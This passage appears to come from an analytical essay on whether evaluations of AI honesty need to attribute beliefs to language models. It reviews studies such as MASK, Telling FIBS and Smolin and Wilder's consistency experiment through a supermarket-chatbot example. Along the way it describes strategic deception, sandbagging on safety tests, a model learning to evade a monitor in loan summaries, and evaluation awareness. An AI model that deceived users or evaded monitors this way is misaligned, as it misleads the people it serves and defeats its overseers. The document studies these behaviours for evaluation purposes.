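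After light fine-tuning, the models played their characters convincingly, giving the character's name and background 98% of the time. Yet the probe still placed the character's false beliefs nearer to falsehoods than to truths, and the models often withdrew the false claims while staying in character. They defended statements that were both true and acceptable to the character 64.9% of the time, so they weren't simply quick to concede. Prompting alone also changed what the models said but barely changed the truth scores.

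These results give MASK some support. If prompting a model to play a character generally leaves its internal sorting of true and false mostly unchanged, then a model that says something false under pressure usually hasn't come to believe it. That makes the Qwen case look like an exception, though these experiments used different models and tested claims about science and history, not about the model itself. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible or familiar a sentence is instead of whether the model believes it.

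But the results don't help to distinguish lying from acting. An actor playing Darwin and a fraud who sells aether detectors both know that there is no luminiferous aether, but only the fraud wants to be believed.

Two of the three measures concern a speaker's commitments: whether it defends a claim and whether it reasons from it. Neither needs access to the model's internals, and a scorekeeper could add both to any evaluation. In the scorekeeper's record, shallow role-play appears as a claim that the speaker abandons when somebody objects and ignores later on. The record can't replace the probe altogether, though. Deeper character training and emergent misalignment led to similar rates of defending false claims but changed the probe's truth scores by quite different amounts. That difference may or may not help to predict anything.

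### Strategic deception

Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. For example, an AI system might deliberately do badly on a safety test so that its developer releases it. They distinguish this from simpler forms of deception, using a scheme biologists developed for animals.

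A stick insect deceives birds with the shape of its body and can't stop. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but it does so by reflex. A dog that whines at the door as though it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff is more complicated, because it depends on how she thinks her opponent will interpret it. She wouldn't bluff if she thought he had seen her cards.

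One way to tell the dog from the poker player is to change what the victim knows. If the dog keeps whining at a sceptical owner, it is probably following a habit. An evaluator could test Max the same way, by having some customers say they are holding the jar and others say they have thrown it away. If Max says "no nuts" only to customers who can't check, the evaluator can report that pattern, with numbers, without attributing a belief to Max.

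Interpreting such a pattern is much harder. Smith and colleagues hold that strategic deception is difficult to consider at all without mental terms, because the concept describes an agent that knows one thing, wants another and acts accordingly. But they allow that a purely behavioural approach might be more fruitful in practice. Evaluators could measure how a model's behaviour changes when it is more obvious that someone is testing it, or detect false statements regardless of what the model believes.

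Saying that deception produces a false belief in its victim is unproblematic here, because nobody doubts that Anna has beliefs. An evaluator can question her to find out whether Max's answers left her with a false one. The only difficulty is the other half of the definition, which requires that Max was trying to mislead her. A test that ignored this requirement would treat the dog and the poker player alike. That may not matter much to a developer who wants fewer misled customers, but it matters a great deal to someone who suspects that a model behaves well only while it is being watched, since a strategic deceiver could adapt to the test.

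### Knowing falsehoods in the transcript

There is a way to keep the word "knowing" while relying only on text. In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set deceptive intent aside and defined a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. Let C be everything in the transcript before the model's last reply. One of the conditions under which they count a model as believing something is that C contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result that states it. Substituting this condition for belief gives a simple test:

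the reply asserts s, and C contains clear evidence that s is false

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a statement that meets this test a contextual falsehood. The verdict doesn't depend on the model's beliefs or on which system wrote the reply. Max's answer to Anna qualifies, because the list in Max's instructions includes cashews. Many of the lies in MASK would also qualify. In 27% of the examples behind Scale AI's leaderboard, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, so there is no need to elicit a belief.

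The test is weaker evidence of knowledge than its name suggests. If the ingredient list were on page 140 of a product catalogue and Max failed to use it, Max's answer would still count as a knowing falsehood, though we would call a shop assistant who overlooked that page careless, not a liar. In this respect the test is closer to the rule against negligent falsehoods than to Mahon's definition. As Hollinsworth and colleagues note, a knowing falsehood in their sense can even be true, which would happen here if the list were out of date. A scorekeeper would do better to record that Max's claim contradicts the ingredient list in its instructions, and leave out "knowingly".

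Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as part of C. The test would therefore also catch Mythos 5.1 when it acknowledged in its reasoning that a conspiracy theory was false and then asserted the theory in its reply, provided the acknowledgement was clear enough. The scorekeeper would only need the reasoning and the reply to conflict, and wouldn't have to assume that the reasoning had caused the reply.

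The test covers some forms of deception and misses others. In these cases, Max's instructions include a correct ingredient list with cashews, except where the table gives something different:

| What Max does | Caught? |
|---|---|
| Says that the pesto contains no nuts | Yes |
| Says that it has just asked the supplier, although a complete log shows no message | Yes |
| Says that the pesto contains no nuts, with no ingredient list in the chat, although it gives the right answer in other chats | No, because the evidence is outside the transcript |
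| Says, truthfully, that the pesto contains no almonds, walnuts or hazelnuts | No, because the statement is true |
| Recommends the pesto for a guest with a nut allergy and doesn't mention the cashews | No, because Max has stated nothing false |
| Repeats a false ingredient list that the supermarket's buyer wrote | No, because the transcript supports the claim |

Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths, and MASK likewise excludes omissions. These exclusions make labelling easier, but the fourth and fifth replies are as dangerous for Anna's guest as the first.

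With a fuller record, the scorekeeper could catch some of these cases, still without attributing beliefs to Max. When Max names three nuts that the pesto doesn't contain, it suggests that the pesto contains no nuts at all. The scorekeeper can record that implicature and compare it with the ingredient list like any other claim. The same applies to Max's recommendation, which suggests that the pesto is safe for the guest.

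When an omission suggests nothing in particular, a scorekeeper needs a standard for what Max should have mentioned, because every answer leaves something out. Anna doesn't need to know where the jars are made, for example. Anthropic's audit scores models on whether they fail "to mention facts that the user would clearly find important". A scorekeeper can apply that standard to the transcript because it depends on what matters to the user, although two scorekeepers may disagree about what is important.

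If the buyer wrote a false list, the fault lies outside Max's conversation, and the scorekeeper has to look at the supermarket's other records. If they show that the buyer knew about the cashews and wanted customers to think there were none, the buyer has lied to Anna in the ordinary sense. The belief and the intent were the buyer's, and Max only passed the lie on.

When no person is behind the deception, comparing chats can tell an evaluator more than any single transcript. Suppose Max mentions the cashews to customers who ask about calories but not to customers who ask about allergies. If this happens in hundreds of chats, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But Max could be working out what each customer would do with the information, like the poker player, or it could have learned, like the dog, that mentioning nuts to worried customers loses sales. To tell which, the evaluator would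 have to repeatedly vary what the customers know and check whether Max's answers change too.

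## Whether attributing beliefs predicts more

Suppose Max has told Anna that the pesto contains cashews, and she then asks for a starter that is safe for her guest. Max's commitment record shows that Max ought not to recommend the pesto, but it doesn't predict whether Max will. If Max does recommend it, the record is still correct, and the scorekeeper adds a contradiction to it. Someone who attributes to Max the belief that the pesto contains cashews and a desire to keep the guest safe should expect Max to suggest something else. If Max recommends the pesto, that is evidence against the attribution.

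Many evaluations don't need such predictions. A tribunal deciding whether the supermarket misled Anna looks at what Max told her. But when the supermarket decides whether to let Max take orders, it needs to know what Max will do in future chats. Counting past failures may be enough for that. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour and reduce it with further training. They treat strategic deception as a separate problem because a deceiver could adapt to the test.

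In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model decided on each loan from the summary. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. A scorekeeper could show that the summaries treated similar applications differently. But the model might have been planning to get past the monitor, as the poker player plans her bluff, or it might only have learned a habit, as the dog did. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely. The summaries fit both descriptions, so the choice between them matters only for predicting what the model would do next. If the researchers changed the monitor, only a planner would look for another way round it.

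### What makes an attribution a good one

Dennett's intentional stance is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by their accuracy, their power (whether they yield predictions in many different circumstances) and their tractability (how easily we can derive those predictions).

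The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but has no predictive power, since we can't tell in advance when an apple will want to fall. The hypothesis that a friend wants coffee is much more useful, because it lets us predict that she will refuse a fifth cup and want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behavior more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

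Lederman and Mahowald apply the same test to language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may reply that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this reply would involve billions of weights, but we can predict much the same answers with almost no effort by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes something up. If it invents a post for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would stop being useful.

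But a scorekeeper could make the same prediction about Lu's office. "Lu teaches at Harvard" commits the model to Lu working in or near Cambridge, and a model whose outputs usually match its commitments will say the office is there. To find out whether attributing beliefs predicts more, we need to measure how consistent a model's different outputs are with one another.

### One hidden number for sixteen answers

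Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could predict many different answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Patients from an American health survey, where the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- Games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who secretly has the role of werewolf. The unknown was whether a particular player was one.
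- Social science experiments, where the unknown was whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

Nine models answered 16 separate prompts about each case. One prompt asked for a probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice between ranges of probability. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 specified when to say yes, using four levels of risk and three ways of describing each level. For a risk of 10%, the kidney prompts were in effect:

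| Description | When to say yes |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10% |
| Costs | Missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | Gain nine points if the patient has the disease, lose one if not |

These are the same decision for anyone who maximises the expected result. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 9p points on average and loses 1 − p, so it is worth taking when p is above 0.1. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

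They then assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Each case has its own z, which is the same for all 16 answers, and each prompt has its own α and β, which are the same for all cases. Together, α and β determine the value of z at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and a larger β makes the change more abrupt.

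Suppose α is 6.6 and β is 3 for one screening prompt. The model is then equally likely to say yes or no when z is about 0.1. It says yes 92% of the time when z is 0.2, and about 10% of the time when z is 0.05. If α were 1.1 and β were 0.5, the model would still be equally likely to say yes or no at about 0.1, but it would say yes 60% of the time at 0.2 and 41% at 0.05. z would then be a weak predictor of the model's decisions.

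Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ordered a pair of cases where the model's answers differed (0.5 for guessing).

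The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one, or a more flexible curve than the formula, made almost no difference, so one number predicted about as well as this kind of statistical model could.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to kinds of prompts they hadn't used to fit the formula. They fitted it to two of the three descriptions, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted answers to the third, such as bets. They also fitted it in two domains and predicted answers in the other. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even when both the description and the domain were new, but were much worse than before for weaker models.

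Weaker models also applied different standards to equivalent decisions, often needing a higher z to accept a bet than to act on the matching threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. A scorekeeper would record a fault if a model gave an event a probability of 60% and then refused a bet at two to one in its favour. Using Smolin and Wilder's method, we can instead treat both answers as evidence of the same number, with a higher bar for bets, and use that bar to predict the next refusal even though the answers conflict.

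Another experiment tested whether z belongs to the model or to a single run of it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers that followed the same reasoning also usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. This suggests making predictions for a particular conversation where possible, just as an evaluator checking for contradictions may choose the conversation as the bearer.

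### Why a sceptic can accept the results

Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their test measures only whether z predicts outputs, and many philosophers think that believing requires something more, such as consciousness or the right kind of internal state.

Suppose a hospital has a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease from facts such as age and blood pressure, then applies whichever threshold, cost or bet the user enters. A single number would predict all of its answers almost perfectly, so the calculator would do better on Smolin and Wilder's test than any language model. Yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator's formula, which is accurate and easy to use, already explains its answers better than a belief would.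 Nobody has a comparably simple formula for a language model.

The strongest models may also work a little like the calculator. Models were asked in every prompt to reason before answering, so they could write down an estimate and then apply the rule they had been given. Smolin and Wilder caution that models don't necessarily work this way, but found that more capable models come closer to it. If a model does write down its estimate, a scorekeeper can take it from the transcript without speculating about a hidden state.

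### Quasi-belief

Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief" to people who want to make such predictions without taking a position on whether the system has a mind. A system has quasi-beliefs if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a believer. Interpretationists use the same test for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

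Attributing quasi-beliefs yields the same predictions as attributing beliefs. If Smolin and Wilder had called z a degree of quasi-belief, every prompt, formula and score in their paper would have been the same. The only difference is that we may conclude less. If Max quasi-believes that the pesto contains cashews, it doesn't follow that Max has a mind, or that Max lies when it tells Anna the opposite, so the verdicts of a test such as MASK would be about quasi-lies.

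Calling z a commitment would be a bigger change. Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of disease, but its other answers lead Smolin and Wilder to estimate z at 0.2. Nobody can hold the model to 20%, because it never gave that figure. Contradictions also affect commitments and beliefs differently. If Max says in one message that the pesto contains cashews and in the next that it doesn't, we can be sure Max is committed to both claims, but it becomes harder to interpret Max as believing either.

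Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-attitudes are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Lederman and Mahowald's answer is that describing ELIZA as a lookup table is more accurate and more powerful, because it also predicts ELIZA's mistakes. If an appropriate scheme of interpretation has to do better than such rivals, ELIZA has no quasi-desires. Someone who interprets Max must then show that no simpler description, such as "Max repeats whatever its instructions contain about the product", works as well.

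Congdon also argues that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. That seems right if we want to know whether Max deserves blame or moral concern, but the supermarket doesn't need an answer to decide whether to let Max take orders.

But adding "quasi-" to a mental term doesn't prevent careless predictions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies of scheming by AI for using mental language that their results don't support. In one study, models distinguished transcripts of tests from other transcripts better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". The critics compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor whose character betrays a friend. The betrayal doesn't predict what the actor will do off stage. Calling the model "quasi-aware" or the character's wishes "quasi-desires" wouldn't make it safer to predict what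 the model or the actor will do in other settings.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers hope to find attitudes by examining a model's internal activity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we need to know which propositions a system represents, not just which concepts are active. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know its attitude to a proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

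Chalmers proposes building "thought loggers", programs that would list a system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log would look much like a commitment record with a column for force, but its entries would come from the system's internals, so they could include goals that never appeared in its outputs. Chalmers expects this to take decades, and current methods fall well short. When researchers edited one model to output that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, it also output advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower.

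Chalmers accepts that an explanation in terms of a system's algorithms will often predict its behaviour better than one in terms of attitudes. He wants such logs mainly because people can understand attitudes, because attitudes give reasons for what a system did, and because they reveal patterns that a list of computations would hide. He also allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a goal.

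In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separate whether language models represent the world from whether they act on what they represent. They argue that the models meet five conditions philosophers have placed on representation: a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect what the model does, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, in this case training.

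One of their examples is a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier used the model's internal activity to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers also left a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it played those equally well, so it hadn't just memorised moves.

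Belief takes more than representation, though, since a street map represents a town but doesn't do anything. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look for dispositions to act, and find the best evidence in coding agents, which break a task into parts, test their work and change the plan when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, the agents keep no memory between sessions, and their behaviour comes from a mixture of training stages and instructions that may not give them a single set of aims. In Goldstein and Levinstein's view, the most serious threat to attributing beliefs is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They conclude that models do represent the world, but that whether models have dispositions to act remains an open question.

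They suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that shared reasoning makes answers more alike. Or a model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent evidence, because if we can explain every inconsistent answer as a lie, attributing a stable belief to the model fits whatever it says and predicts nothing.

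### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal evidence alone can establish belief, mainly because a model might accept claims without believing them. They take this notion of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992). Accepting a claim means treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a shop assistant might believe that an unlabelled sauce is almost certainly free of nuts, yet accept that it contains nuts when she serves a customer with an allergy. With the next customer, who has no allergy, she treats the sauce as safe again, because what she accepts depends on the stakes even though her belief stays the same.

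Researchers usually look for beliefs with truth probes like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used. Friedman and Duede argue that such probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance, because both affect what a model outputs and both can occur across many subjects. They also share the worry that a probe may track something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts. To tell belief from acceptance, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change.

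Smolin and Wilder's experiment did vary the stakes, so it can go some way towards meeting this objection. In the strongest models, the tipping points were close to the ones that the prompts called for, whether the prompt described a threshold, a cost or a bet. The simplest explanation is that the stakes changed the decision and left the estimate alone, as they should if z is a belief. The results for weaker models are harder to interpret. Suppose that a bet makes a model shift its estimate by an amount c on the logit scale. Then

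α + β × (logit(z) + c) = (α + βc) + β × logit(z)

The right-hand side is the original formula with a different α, so the fit can't show whether the bet changed the model's estimate or only the threshold for acting on it. The stakes were also only numbers in a prompt, and a model might respond differently to real consequences.

Friedman and Duede recommend studying a model's behaviour across many settings before examining its internals. They would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available, and the length and content of the earlier conversation. They favour severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They accept that findings from one setting may not hold in another, and see this as a reason for caution rather than a weakness of the method.

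One of Friedman and Duede's examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues. Models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. They then debated the subject, read about it or faced attempts to persuade them, and answered again. Both their stated views and their choices shifted. Geng and colleagues describe this as a change in belief, but Friedman and Duede point out that the result can be stated without assuming that the models believe anything. An evaluator could equally record it as a change in commitments, followed by a matching change in conduct.

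The distinction between belief and acceptance matters less for recording commitments than for predicting what someone will say. A shop assistant who tells a customer that the sauce contains nuts is committed to that claim whether she believes it or only accepts it. But someone predicting what she will tell the next customer needs to know whether the stakes influenced her answer.

### A record with statistics

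An evaluator could try to predict Max's behaviour from its commitments and how often it has honoured similar ones. The best evidence that this can work comes from Smolin and Wilder's own data. They compared predictions based on all of a model's other answers about a case with predictions based only on the probability it stated. For the best models, the stated probability performed over 90% as well as the other answers, measured by how far concordance exceeded the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give over 0.86.

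A stated probability is a graded commitment, and the other ingredients, α and β, can be read as statistics about how the model honours it. This is clearest in the version of the formula that Smolin and Wilder used for new kinds of prompt:

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold that follows from the instructions, such as 0.1 for the bet that gains nine points. With the stated probability in place of z, an α of 0 and a very large β mean the model almost always says yes when its stated probability is above the threshold and no when it is below, which is what it has committed itself to doing. An α other than 0 means the model leans towards yes or no, and a small β means its answers follow its stated probabilities unreliably. The formula predicts what the model will do from what it ought to do and how far it usually departs from that.

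Suppose the supermarket tells Max to warn customers whenever the chance that a jar contains cashews is at least 10%, and Max states a 20% chance for one jar. Max then ought to warn Anna. If Max gave a warning in 184 of 200 earlier chats where it had stated about 20%, the evaluator can predict a warning with 92% probability. Someone who attributed a degree of belief of 0.2 to Max and fitted the formula to the same chats would probably get about the same figure.

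Belief attribution does better with weaker models, whose stated probabilities are a poor guide to their other answers. But the record includes those other answers too, so an evaluator can combine them as Smolin and Wilder did and get z again. In these experiments, then, attributing a belief and summarising a record give the same prediction.

The two approaches could differ in what they predict when Max faces a new kind of situation. Suppose Max acts on its commitments in 98% of ordinary chats but only 60% of chats in which the supermarket has told it to increase sales. Next month, the supermarket will tell Max that it will be replaced if too many customers complain. The evaluator doesn't know which percentage to use, if either. Someone who thinks Max wants to please the supermarket might predict that Max will become more careful about allergies, because a sick guest would lead to a complaint.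 Someone who thinks Max just follows the wording of its latest instruction would expect no such change.

That first prediction depends mostly on the desire attributed to Max, which Smolin and Wilder's experiment didn't measure. Their prompts stated the aim or the payoffs in most of the decisions, and each decision stood alone. They leave longer tasks for future research. The attribution is also only as reliable as the evidence for it, which consists of the same chats that produced the 98% and the 60%.

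A prediction can also change the behavior it is about. According to mindshaping, a philosophical view that Friedman and Duede discuss, attributing a belief to people describes them and gives them and others a standard for how they should act, and social pressure then makes them easier to predict. Holding people to their commitments has a similar effect. It will make Max easier to predict only if somebody builds that effect in, for example by training the model on the cases where it failed to give a warning. After that, the figure of 184 in 200 would no longer apply, and the evaluator would have to count again.

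The supermarket could compare the two methods before it changes the instruction. One evaluator would predict Max's answers from the commitment record and the past percentages, and another from the beliefs and desires that seem to fit Max best. Both would write down predictions for the same new chats, including some where the methods disagree. If the second evaluator's predictions were clearly better, that would be a reason to attribute beliefs and desires, or quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, to Max when predicting what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.
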